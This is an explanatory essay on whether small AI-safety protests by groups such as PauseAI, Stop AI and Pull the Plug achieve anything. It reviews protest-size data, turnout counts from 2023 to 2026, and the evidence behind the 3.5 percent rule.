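# Whether small pickets and vigils at AI labs and parliaments achieve anything

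## What counts as a small protest and what counts as an achievement

Since 2023, people worried about artificial intelligence have been protesting outside AI companies' offices, parliaments, and the summits where governments discuss the technology. Most of them want companies to stop building more powerful systems, at least until someone can show that such systems are safe. Turnouts usually range from a few people to a few dozen. People were asking whether protests this small can achieve anything long before AI, but social scientists have mostly studied much larger ones. People also tend to argue about the question without first agreeing on what counts as small or as an achievement.

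### Forms of protest, and a line at 100

A picket is a group that stands with signs outside the building of the institution it is addressing, usually for a few hours. The word comes from labour disputes, where strikers stand at the gate to keep others from going in to work, but protest pickets normally let people through. A vigil is a quiet, sustained presence at one place, kept by one person or a few, for days or years. At a rally, people gather in one spot to hear speakers or to chant. A march moves along a route. A hunger striker refuses food in public to press a demand. These forms often overlap. Hunger strikers often sit outside the building of the people they are addressing, which makes the strike a vigil too, and many marches include a rally.

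The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of the Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, collects public data on political protest in the United States (Harvard's Ash Center, *Crowd Counting Consortium*). Under its *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, coders include a vigil only if the people there voice a political grievance, so a vigil against police violence counts but a candlelit gathering for the dead does not. There is no minimum size, so one person with a sign can be an event. Coders record each day of a multi-day protest separately, so someone who stood outside a state capitol every day for a year could appear 365 times.

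A small protest here means one with about 100 people or fewer, including a lone protester. This is close to the cut-off used by ACLED (2026), a project that logs political violence and protest around the world. It classes crowds of fewer than 20 as "very small", 20 to 99 as "small", and 100 to 999 as "medium". The split at 20 matters because 12 people, unlike 90, can't look like a crowd in a photograph.

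### Most protests are this small

A picket of 30 people is a decent turnout by the standard of protests in general, though most passers-by would think it poor. In the National Study of Protest Events (NSPE), the first attempt at a nationally representative picture of protest size in the United States, half of the events had 15 people or fewer, 60 percent had 25 or fewer and 80 percent had 50 or fewer. The 90th percentile was 125, so between 80 and 90 percent of American protests draw fewer than 100 people. The average was 61, about four times the median, because a few big events pull it up.

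The same study gives some idea of how typical an AI picket is in other respects. Three-quarters of the events involved signs or banners, and the most common locations were pavements and the fronts of buildings. Businesses were fairly common targets, but research labs were among the rarest, and hunger strikes were among the rarest tactics.

Police records show the same pattern. *Size Matters* (Biggs, 2015) uses a catalogue of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991, which other researchers compiled mainly from the files of three police forces. The median demonstration had two dozen people. The true median may well be lower, because most of the figures are the numbers organisers expected when they applied for a permit, and organisers tend to exaggerate. Biggs also found that newspapers greatly underrepresent small protests. Events of 25 people or fewer made up more than half of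 the Washington total, but only 7 percent of American demonstrations and 5 percent of British ones in catalogues compiled from newspapers.

Researchers who study protest through newspapers have written a good deal about this gap. Biggs argues that it matters much less to anyone counting protesters instead of protests, because a few huge events supply most of the people. Only 1 percent of the Washington demonstrations had more than 10,000 people, but they accounted for 69 percent of all demonstrators. Averages are therefore close to useless as a guide to the typical protest, as the Consortium's own tallies show:

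- In February 2021 coders found 980 protests with 29,000 to 35,000 people, according to the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Monthly Review* (2021). They had a crowd size for only about half of the events. Dividing by that half gives 60 to 70 people each, close to the NSPE's average.
- Over the four years to January 2021, a period with several enormous days of protest, Good Authority's *The Trump years launched the biggest sustained protest movement in U.S. history* put the total at nearly 60,000 protests and 21 to 31 million people, or roughly 350 to 520 each.
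- For a single day, the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days* (2025) gives 2 to 4.8 million people at more than 2,150 actions. That is around a thousand each at the very least.

The counts are also incomplete, mostly for small protests. Coders had no size for 18 percent of the No Kings events, and almost all of those were in small towns. Good Authority's *In Trump's America, who's protesting and why*, which reports the count for May 2017, says the count probably missed some events, since the mainstream press often ignores small ones. ACLED's software labels an event "small" when no source gives a size, partly on the assumption that protests of fewer than 20 people are much less frequent. That assumption seems to conflict with the NSPE, where such protests are more than half of the total. It may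 be right for the events in ACLED's own files, which depend on somebody having reported them, but wrong for protests in general.

*Protests*, a review of worldwide data by four economists (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024), lists nine public data sets. One leaves out protests of fewer than 50 people and another those of fewer than 25. The one the review relies on, GDELT, uses software to pick events out of news feeds and holds 1.2 million protests from 1980 to 2020, but the variables listed for it do not include crowd size. The review classes 95.6 percent of these protests as one-shot events, meaning that they fall outside any sustained or annually recurring movement. But to count as a sustained movement, protests across a whole country must run at more than twice their usual level for about ten days, so one woman's ten-year vigil would not qualify, and neither would a group's monthly pickets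 of the same office.

### The groups

The group that appears most often in this account is PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutchman who had put his job on hold out of fear of what AI might do, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to its *About Us* page, the group wants to pause "frontier" development, meaning work on the most capable systems, until developers can prove it safe and the public can keep it under democratic control. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, belongs to the same network and runs its own campaigns. Three other groups recur, none of them a PauseAI chapter. Stop AI wants to end frontier development permanently, Stop the AI Race opposes the competition between AI companies, and Pull the Plug is another protest group.

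### What there is to achieve

Some protest is purely expressive. People want to say a thing in public, they say it, and they go home having done what they came for. That is a perfectly good reason to stand on a pavement, but the groups above want something to change, so an achievement has to be a change outside the protest itself. The candidates, in rough order of distance from the pavement, are these:

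1. A report in the press.
2. A new recruit, meaning someone who comes to the next protest or joins the group.
3. A changed opinion in somebody who saw the protest or read about it.
4. A meeting with a legislator, or with an employee of the company.
5. A speech in a legislature, or a vote.
6. A decision by a company, such as delaying the release of a system.
7. A law.

Achieving one thing on this list usually doesn't lead to the next. A reporter can write up a picket in a way that makes readers like the cause less, and a legislator can hold a friendly meeting and vote the other way. Even when one step does sometimes lead to the next, few pickets get through several. If, to use invented figures, one picket in three gets a press report, one report in ten leads to a meeting with a legislator, and one such meeting in twenty leads to a speech, it would take 600 pickets on average to get one speech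 that way. The steps can also happen out of order. For example, an employee may stop to talk to protesters on the way in to work without any press report coming first.

The order also reflects how easily anyone can tell whether the protest caused the outcome. A picket is plainly a cause of a newspaper photograph of it. But by the time a parliament passes a law, hundreds of people have worked on it for their own reasons, and 30 people with signs are one influence among many. So the outcomes a group can most easily claim are the ones that matter least by themselves. PauseAI's published milestones are mostly protests, along with a training event and the network's growth into more countries. The list is a short organisational history, not an admission of failure, but every item on it is either an activity or an outcome close to the protest itself.

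### What would have happened anyway

A protest achieved something if things would have gone differently without it. Researchers call what would have happened without the protest the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, and the obvious substitutes for it are bad.

In another example with invented figures, a group pickets a company's office in one city, and over the next year support for a pause there rises from 36 percent to 42. In a second city, where nobody pickets, support stays at 30 percent. The picket may not have caused the six-point rise, because a group can picket only where it has members, and it finds members where people are already coming round to its view. If support in the first city had also risen from 30 percent to 36 in the year before the picket, the best guess is that it would have reached about 42 anyway, and that the picket had almost no effect. This would be reverse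 causation, because growing support produced the protest. A correlation between protests and favourable opinion therefore proves very little, however many cities are compared.

Some evidence supports this worry. Cantoni and colleagues find, in surveys from around the world, that people who are interested in politics, who prefer democracy and who often talk politics with friends are more likely to have protested. They note that these patterns do not establish causes. Still, if attitudes partly determine who protests, places with different attitudes will have different amounts of protest before protest has had any effect.

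Timing causes a similar problem, especially for AI protests. PauseAI protested at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries ahead of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and again for the French summit in February 2025. Anything a government announced about AI in those weeks came shortly after a protest, and would have done so even if the protests had no effect, because the summit set the date for both. Timing can also make protests look less effective than they were. Groups often protest when they are about to lose, such as on the eve of a hostile vote, so a picket that slightly reduced the defeat will seem to have done nothing. Researchers have found ways round some of this, for instance by studying differences in turnout caused by rain, which are unrelated to people's politics.

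### Two questions that sound like one

When people ask whether one more protest of 30 people would do anything, they regularly get evidence about whether protest works in general, and that evidence comes overwhelmingly from big events. In the working-paper version of their review, *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) warned that scholars may favour protests that are large or successful, and that choosing cases this way could badly distort the field's conclusions. Biggs advised other researchers to record large events accurately rather than worry about unreported small ones. That is sensible if the aim is to measure how many people in a country are protesting, but it doesn't help an organiser with 30 volunteers.

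Protest in general and small pickets in particular could easily differ in whether they work. Protest might work on the whole because a handful of giant marches change governments, while nearly everything else changes nothing. Or small pickets might reliably have a modest effect that no national statistic would record, such as giving an uneasy employee somebody to talk to. The effect of 30 people also depends on what they add to. If they join a march of 10,000, they make it 0.3 percent bigger. Outside an office that nobody has ever picketed, they are the only protest. If they picket the same office for a twelfth month running, their persistence might build pressure or people might stop noticing them, and only evidence can show which.

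A second counterfactual is how else the volunteers could use their time. A picket of thirty people for three hours takes 90 volunteer hours. It might achieve more than staying at home but less than spending those hours on letters, phone calls and requests for meetings.

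## Small protests about AI from 2023 to 2026

Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023, outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. The only other person who came was Joseph Miller, who now directs the group. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) attributes this account to Miller.

The DeepMind protest was probably the one of 19 to 22 May, the only entry that names the company on PauseAI's online list of 2023 protests. If so, it came a few days before the Brussels picket that PauseAI calls its first public action, so the group may have adopted it afterwards. The list has fourteen entries between 19 May and 1 November, six of them in London and the others in places from San Francisco to Melbourne. It gives no turnout figures.

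PauseAI marks two of the fourteen as not officially its own. Holly Elmore led one of them at Meta on 29 September, to protest against the company's practice of publishing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run the system. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate advocacy group, praised the protest in its newsletter but did not say how many people came.

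### Protests timed to the summits

PauseAI held its first coordinated day of protest on Saturday 21 October 2023, eleven days before governments and companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The organisers announced protests in seven places across six countries and called it the largest AI safety protest so far. They wanted policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence (an AI more capable than any human), with rules that apply before training starts. They asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and asked summit attendees to put safety ahead of economic growth.

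One attendee estimated that 30 to 40 people came to the San Francisco protest. About 80 percent of them were already acquaintances from local circles that discuss AI risk. The same attendee guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past during its two hours, and that perhaps one group in four took a leaflet. The organiser put the cost at about $2,000, excluding a salary. One protester objected that the attendees bore most of the cost, and put the total above $10,000 by valuing their time at $100 an hour or more.

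PauseAI then protested at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the summit's opening day. About 20 people seem to have come, judging by a commenter's reading of PauseAI UK's attendance figures. The group gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco the following February.

In May 2024, before the Seoul summit, PauseAI organised protests in thirteen countries, about twice as many as in October. The British turnout was again about 20. In February 2025, before the Paris summit, it held another coordinated day and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. PauseAI describes that day as larger than the one before, but Miller accepts that fewer people came in Britain than in 2024. He says he was busy and put far less work into organising it. Until about the spring of 2025, no PauseAI UK protest had drawn as many as 50 people. The coordinated days grew by adding countries, while the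 individual protests with published counts stayed at a few dozen people or fewer.

None of the three summits produced an agreement to pause. At Bletchley, governments signed a declaration about working together on the risks. At Seoul, a group of AI companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about how they would assess and manage severe risks.

Promises like these gave PauseAI something narrower to protest about. On 30 June 2025 it returned to DeepMind's London office and accused the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the risk assessment it had promised. The slogan was "AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops". PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. Someone compiling a list of AI protests put attendance at about 60, while a commenter who had read the attendance figures thought that more than 100 people had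 signed up and about 75 had come.

PauseAI had just held its first training conference in London, with about 60 volunteers from around the world. Miller has said the group uses conferences to raise turnout at protests held around the same time, because people sign up more readily for a conference. So quite a few of the protesters at DeepMind may have been PauseAI's own organisers from abroad. An open letter to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, followed in August.

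### Larger marches in 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK held its first sizeable march with other groups. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, which a former film-industry story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set up a few months earlier. The marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past Meta and DeepMind to Google, then sat down in small groups to discuss their fears about AI. Their main demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause.

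The crowd wanted many other things as well. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who feared for their work, and people worried about data centres and water or about human extinction. One speaker talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A first-time protester who came because of extinction risk thought most of the speeches were generic complaints about big technology companies, and doubted he would come to another joint march.

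PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers in its press release. Transformer reported about 300 at the peak and gave Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 over the whole day, including the discussions. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The figures of 300 and 500 can both be right, because people arrive and leave at different times, but thousands seems far too many. The first-time protester guessed 300, with a likely range of 200 to 500. Miller also estimated 300 but considers his figure highly uncertain, because the crowd was too big to see all at once.

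In March, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic in San Francisco and then marched to OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism. The organiser, Stop the AI Race, demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to pausing. Michaël Trazzi, who leads the group, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. In July he led another march, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle, while Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a report for a San Francisco news site, gives the number as "hundreds". The demand was now for an international agreement, including China, to stop training larger models while leaving existing ones in use.

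In mid-September PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street. Foot dates the protest to a Tuesday, which would be the 15th, but International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday the 16th. Foot does not say how many people attended, but he reports a surge in sign-ups to the campaign.

On 20 October 2026, a new organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development and new laws from Congress. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded it that summer. About two dozen people came to the protest outside OpenAI in San Francisco (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)), slightly fewer than the 30 to 40 who had turned out in the city for PauseAI's coordinated day of protest three years earlier. The walkout was on a Tuesday, though, and the PauseAI protest was on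 a Saturday.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and two groups protested at its San Francisco headquarters that day. The first wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. Its speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* counts more than 100 protesters but doesn't split them between the two rallies. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its prospectus for investors that letting AI systems design their next generations unsupervised would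 not be safe.

Two days later, on Saturday 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's central London offices to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both report "hundreds" of marchers. They may not be independent, since both outlets are Turkish and both describe the February march in almost the same words as PauseAI's press release, including its count of more than 300. The highest figure, about 1,000 mostly young people, comes from a correspondent of the Russian news agency TASS, cited in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* ("Put AI on pause"). It is one reporter's estimate, with no explanation of how it was made. A few hundred is the safer estimate, but 1,000 is possible.

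At the start of December, a 22-year-old was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Pull the Plug had called a London march for Saturday 5 December, separately from PauseAI UK. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group demands regulation and more democratic control of AI, but not a pause.

### What the companies and the government answered

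Hassabis had said before the February march that he would support a pause in principle. His company, DeepMind, said more generally in Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that it was committed to developing AI safely and would keep providing information about its models. Amodei rejected the central demand in an essay at the beginning of December, arguing that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes him as writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable." But he also said he wanted the industry to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

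On the Tuesday that Foot gives as the date of the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. This was the closest the British government came to a reply, but her description fits the industry's own researchers better than the protesters.

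### The counts side by side

| Date | Place | Organiser | Target | Turnout | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, probably May | London | Alistair Stewart, PauseAI UK | Google DeepMind | 2 | Joseph Miller, the other protester |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco, one of seven places | PauseAI | Governments and companies before the Bletchley summit | 30–40 | A participant |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | PauseAI | AI Safety Summit | About 20 | A commenter, from PauseAI UK's figures |
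| February 2024 | San Francisco | PauseAI | OpenAI | No count | |
| May 2024 | Britain, one of thirteen countries | PauseAI | Seoul summit | About 20 | The same commenter |
| February 2025 | Britain, one of many countries | PauseAI | Paris summit | Fewer than in May 2024 | Miller |
| 30 June 2025 | London | PauseAI | Google DeepMind | 60–75 | A compiler of AI protests; the same commenter |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Google | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | PauseAI; Pull the Plug |
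| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle |
| Mid-September 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Downing Street | No count | |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, one of 50 cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | OpenAI, Congress | About two dozen | KQED |
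| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | Campaigners against recursive self-improvement; Stop AI | Anthropic | More than 100 | International Business Times UK |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Downing Street | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Anews and Yeni Şafak; TASS |

Every protest up to the end of 2025 with a published count was small by the 100-person cut-off. In 2026 only the October picket certainly was, though the two November rallies at Anthropic may each have been small too. Up to 2025, almost all the counts come from participants or sympathisers, and the table has no police figures for any year. It also over-represents protests that were big enough, or well enough connected, for somebody to record a number. For example, it omits 49 of the 50 places in Irreplaceable's walkout.

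### Is attendance doubling?

PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. Miller told Foot that the group's growth was "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI", and he expects the two to keep moving together because he thinks AI progress brings people in. If he is right, the case for holding small protests is much stronger, because a protest of 20 people could be an early stage of something much larger.

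A commenter who supports PauseAI's work and hopes it gets funding doubted the claim that its protests were growing exponentially. His main objection was that the February 2026 march was a joint event with Pull the Plug. The two groups had said they were represented in equal numbers, so about 150 of the 300 marchers were there for PauseAI. He counted 20, 20, 40 and 150 people asking for a pause at four protests over about two and a half years, and didn't think this clearly showed exponential growth. He also pointed out that 300 marchers looked like an unusually good turnout against PauseAI's 227 sign-ups, but many of the 300 had signed up through Pull the Plug.

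Miller conceded most of this. He said he had never meant seven months as an exact figure, only that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He thought 150 was somewhat too low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both. Another marcher, also going by sign-ups, thought Pull the Plug's people had outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one, which would leave PauseAI only about 75. The first-time protester saw PauseAI's messages on about half the placards, which is closer to Miller's view, although he took one himself from the organisers' supply.

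The doubling time depends heavily on which of these figures one uses:

| Who counts | Starting point | End point | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present, from the two-person protest | 2 in May 2023 | 300 in February 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Everyone present, from Bletchley Park | 20 in November 2023 | 300 in February 2026 | 7 months |
| PauseAI's people, if they were half the march | 20 in November 2023 | 150 in February 2026 | 10 months |
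| PauseAI's people, if they were a quarter of it | 20 in November 2023 | 75 in February 2026 | 15 months |
| Everyone present, San Francisco | 35 in October 2023 | 200 in March 2026 | 12 months |

The seven-month figure results from starting at Bletchley Park and crediting PauseAI with the whole February march. Growth is slower without Pull the Plug's half of the march, but it does not disappear.

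Two points can't show whether growth is exponential, though, so the figures between them matter. The commenter didn't say which protest his figure of 40 was for. If it was the one at DeepMind in June 2025, it conflicts with his own estimate of about 75 for that day. Using 75 instead helps Miller's case, because attendance would then have gone from 20 in May 2024 to 75 and then 150, doubling about every seven months at first and then in eight. But the 75 probably included volunteers who had come for the conference. And if only a quarter of the February marchers were PauseAI's, there was no growth between June 2025 and February 2026.

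The November march is a cleaner test in one respect, because press reports name PauseAI UK as its only organiser. Doubling every seven months would have given about 710 people by then if the starting figure was 300, or about 360 if it was 150. "Hundreds" fits either number, and the TASS figure exceeds both. The march also followed the September surge in sign-ups, so a high turnout could reflect a few weeks of dramatic news rather than a steady trend. Miller had wanted PauseAI UK's next big protest to be at least twice the size of February's, and only the TASS figure clearly meets that target.

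San Francisco's 2026 protests drew nearly 200 people, over 200, about two dozen and more than 100, in that order. Different groups ran them, and the last two fell on working days, so these figures aren't good evidence of decline, but they don't show repeated doubling either.

The growth in turnout also depends on which protests are counted. In the press release for the February march, Miller said that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", but by his own account the February 2025 protest was smaller than the one before it. He attributed the dip to a lack of organising work and said that turnout always depends strongly on how much work goes in. That is probably true, and it makes turnout a poor measure of public concern, because an organiser who becomes full-time will draw bigger crowds even if nobody has changed their mind. Miller began working mainly for PauseAI UK in about the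 spring of 2025, shortly before the numbers rose.

He estimated that the group's core in 2026 was about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turn up when asked. If the trend did hold, the commenter reckoned, the 300 marchers of February 2026 would become about 10,000 by early 2029. PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which a million people march in Westminster, but that depends on an AI disaster suddenly bringing people out, on top of the steady doubling.

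## The claim that 3.5 percent of a population is enough

A million people in Westminster would be about 1.5 percent of the British population. Many campaigners have 3.5 percent in mind, because they have heard that no movement of that size has ever failed. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, who based it on one set of historical campaigns. Most of the problems with it come from applying it to other kinds of campaigns.

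### Where the figure comes from

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built a data set called NAVCO, whose original version covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Every campaign in it aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede from a state. It includes the Indian independence movement and the uprisings that removed Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000. In their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan reported that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

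The 3.5 percent figure came after the book. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews 2020) traces it to a workshop for activists that Chenoweth was preparing. Chenoweth went back to the participation data, found that every campaign in which at least 3.5 percent of the population took part had won, and announced this in a 2013 TEDx talk.

The number of people "taking part" here means the number at the campaign's single largest event, usually a mass demonstration. Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, points out that it is not a running total over the whole campaign. To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated goal in full and make a discernible difference to the outcome. Commons Library says the goal had to be achieved within a year of the campaign's peak, while Matthews says within two years of its end. A campaign that won large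 concessions but missed its goal counted only as a limited success.

Chenoweth has offered three reasons why the size of one crowd might predict a government's fall. A crowd that big disrupts the economy and the ordinary work of government. It is a sign that many more people sympathise from home. It can also persuade officials, army officers and business leaders that the government is going to lose, so they change sides while they can.

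### How far away a march of 300 is

Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5 percent is about 2.4 million. Denver7, a Colorado television station, puts the figure for the United States at about 12 million. The march past the AI companies' London offices in February 2026 drew 300 people and would have had to be 8,000 times bigger to reach the British threshold. If attendance kept doubling every seven months from there, PauseAI UK would reach 2.4 million in the autumn of 2033, after 13 doublings. An American protest of 300 would have to be 40,000 times bigger.

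Chenoweth's data do not imply that protests need 3.5 percent of a population to achieve anything. If that were required, every AI protest so far would have been a waste of time, except as a very early step toward that size.

### Chenoweth's own cautions

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024, first published in 2020), Chenoweth calls the figure a descriptive statistic about past movements, and a tendency rather than a law. Momentum, organisation and strategic leadership probably matter about as much as turnout, and often precede it.

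Few countries have ever had 3.5 percent of their people at one protest, so the original perfect record was based on a small number of campaigns. In a hypothetical set of 20 campaigns, each with a one in ten chance of failing, all 20 would still succeed about one time in eight.

Not every movement that passed 3.5 percent has succeeded. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, lists a second exception that Chenoweth has found, Brunei in 1962. Chenoweth's summary names only Bahrain, but it covers nonviolent movements, and the Brunei rising was an armed revolt that British troops put down.

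Chenoweth says nobody knows whether the pattern will hold for activists who set out to reach 3.5 percent, especially if they skip building alliances and local organisations. The campaigns in the data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and mostly before people could organise online. Their leaders had to do that work to draw such large crowds. Rupert Read, then a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, made a similar point to fellow activists in 2019. He said the movements that passed 3.5 percent had never been aiming for it, so it was a side effect of success and a poor goal.

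### Extinction Rebellion's use of it

Few others in Extinction Rebellion seem to have shared his doubts. The group said on its American website that research showed conclusively that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" once 3.5 percent of people keep up their resistance. Matthews, who belongs to Extinction Rebellion, examined its public statements and concluded that it was misusing the research. His main objection is that NAVCO includes no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, all countries where the group was active. It also includes no campaigns for a climate law and no strikes over pay. In a 2016 radio interview, Chenoweth said of anti-war, anti-nuclear and economic campaigns that "we don't know yet" whether the same success rates apply.

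Matthews also gives a reason to expect democracies to differ from autocracies. An autocratic government facing a huge crowd has few options besides force, and it can lose the loyalty of its own side if it uses force on peaceful people. A democratic government can survive a very large protest without conceding the main demand by adopting a few of the movement's other demands, offering its leaders positions, or steering them into official processes that use up their energy.

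Brian Martin, a scholar of nonviolent action, disagrees. In *Towards strategic rioting?* he argues that Chenoweth and Stephan's findings can be applied to campaigns within a political system, such as the American civil rights movement. He may be right about their broad finding that nonviolence tends to work better than violence, but a numerical threshold is much harder to apply to other cases because it depends on the particular governments and campaigns in the sample.

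On 27 September 2019 about 170,000 people in New Zealand, 3.5 percent of the population, joined a climate strike, and Greenpeace's New Zealand branch announced that this was "enough to change our world". But the strikers weren't trying to bring down the government, and nobody had said which climate policies amounted to victory, so it is hard to say what would have counted as the rule holding or failing.

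### A dispute over what counts as nonviolent

Alexei Anisin criticizes the data on other grounds. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), he argues that earlier research paid too little attention to unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, and to protesters who turned violent in response to attacks. He also added campaigns from the nineteenth century and some from the twentieth that the original researchers had left out. With those changes, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48 percent of the time, a lower rate than in earlier studies.

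*Learning from Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, a reply in the same journal, accepts that his questions about the data set are useful and lists several other factors the data set neglects. But it says he judges the research against an idealised picture of how medicine and science work.

Anisin's criticism weakens the claim that nonviolence wins more than it weakens the 3.5 percent figure, because stone-throwing by some protesters doesn't change how many people took part. His point about omitted campaigns could matter more for the figure, since one more failure above 3.5 percent would weaken a rule based on so few cases.

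### The No Kings protests

The figure returned to American politics in 2025 with the No Kings protests. Estimates for the June protests run from 2 million to 6 million people, or roughly 0.6 to 1.8 percent of the population. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* gives nearly 7 million, or about 2 percent, for October. Organisers planned more than 3,000 events for 28 March 2026 and predicted the biggest protest in American history, according to Michigan Public (2026).

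After the October protests, some supporters told Denver7 that the country had already reached the threshold, because 5 million in June plus 7 million in October makes 12 million. This confuses a running total with peak participation. It also double-counts anyone who went to both protests, and the keenest protesters are the most likely to have done so.

Supporters at the Center for American Progress make a better case, arguing that 3.5 percent turnout indicates deeper support among people who stay at home, which can hasten defections by business leaders, officials and members of the governing party. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) doubted any such effect, saying a rally of 12 million people would be unlikely to make the administration reverse course when more than 77 million had voted for Trump.

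If the United States is becoming authoritarian, as some people think, Chenoweth's data may be growing more relevant to it. But the record of countries in that position is not encouraging. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites a study of 96 episodes in which democracies began to erode between 1900 and 2019. Nearly 70 percent of the countries ended up under authoritarian rule, though other studies find that most such countries, especially in the last 30 years, eventually recovered.

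People in Britain have applied the figure even more loosely. The New World's *The “3.5% rule” needs protesting* criticises people for invoking it for an online petition asking Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to call an election. Chenoweth was counting people who turned up, often at some risk, whereas signing a petition takes a minute.

### Two inferences people draw

The data don't show that a group seeking a policy from a democratic government will win if it reaches 3.5 percent of the population. The threshold for such a group could be higher, because the government can point to the voters who elected it, or lower, because a party may adopt a popular demand to win a close election without any mass protest. Private companies would also make much of the decision to pause AI development, and an international agreement would have to include governments whose citizens may never have protested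 about AI.

Even if every campaign that mobilised at least 3.5 percent of a population succeeded, it would not follow that smaller campaigns fail. Chenoweth reports that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, wrongly states in an explanation of the rule that most successful movements tended to reach the threshold.

The movements that won with less than 3.5 percent were still mass movements, so their success should give little encouragement to the organiser of a 30-person picket. Half of one percent of Britain, for instance, is about 345,000 people. Chenoweth's data don't show whether protests work when they are thousands of times smaller and seek something much more modest than a change of government.

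### Whether bigger crowds win more

Chenoweth also found that larger movements won more often. This could be reverse causation, since people may turn out in large numbers when they can see the government is about to give in anyway. During the Iranian revolution, for example, the Shah's openness to reform encouraged more people to protest.

*Friday on my mind* (Butcher and Pinckney, 2022) avoids this problem by using the day of the week. In mostly Muslim countries, many people attend Friday prayers, which makes it easier to gather a crowd afterwards. Protests are therefore bigger on Fridays for reasons unrelated to whether the government is about to concede. In the 14 mostly Muslim countries in the paper's first data set, which covers 1990 to 2012, protests averaged about 16,000 people on Fridays and 7,800 on other days.

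In a simple comparison, large protests won slightly more concessions than small ones, in line with most earlier research. But the relationship reversed when the analysis used only the extra turnout due to Fridays. Going from about 100 protesters, the turnout on a typical day in the data, to about 12,000 lowered the chance of a concession by 9.5 percentage points. The test was repeated on 34 mostly Muslim countries between 2003 and 2015, using a different measure of concessions. There, going from about 1,270 protesters to 27,000 lowered the chance by 17 points.

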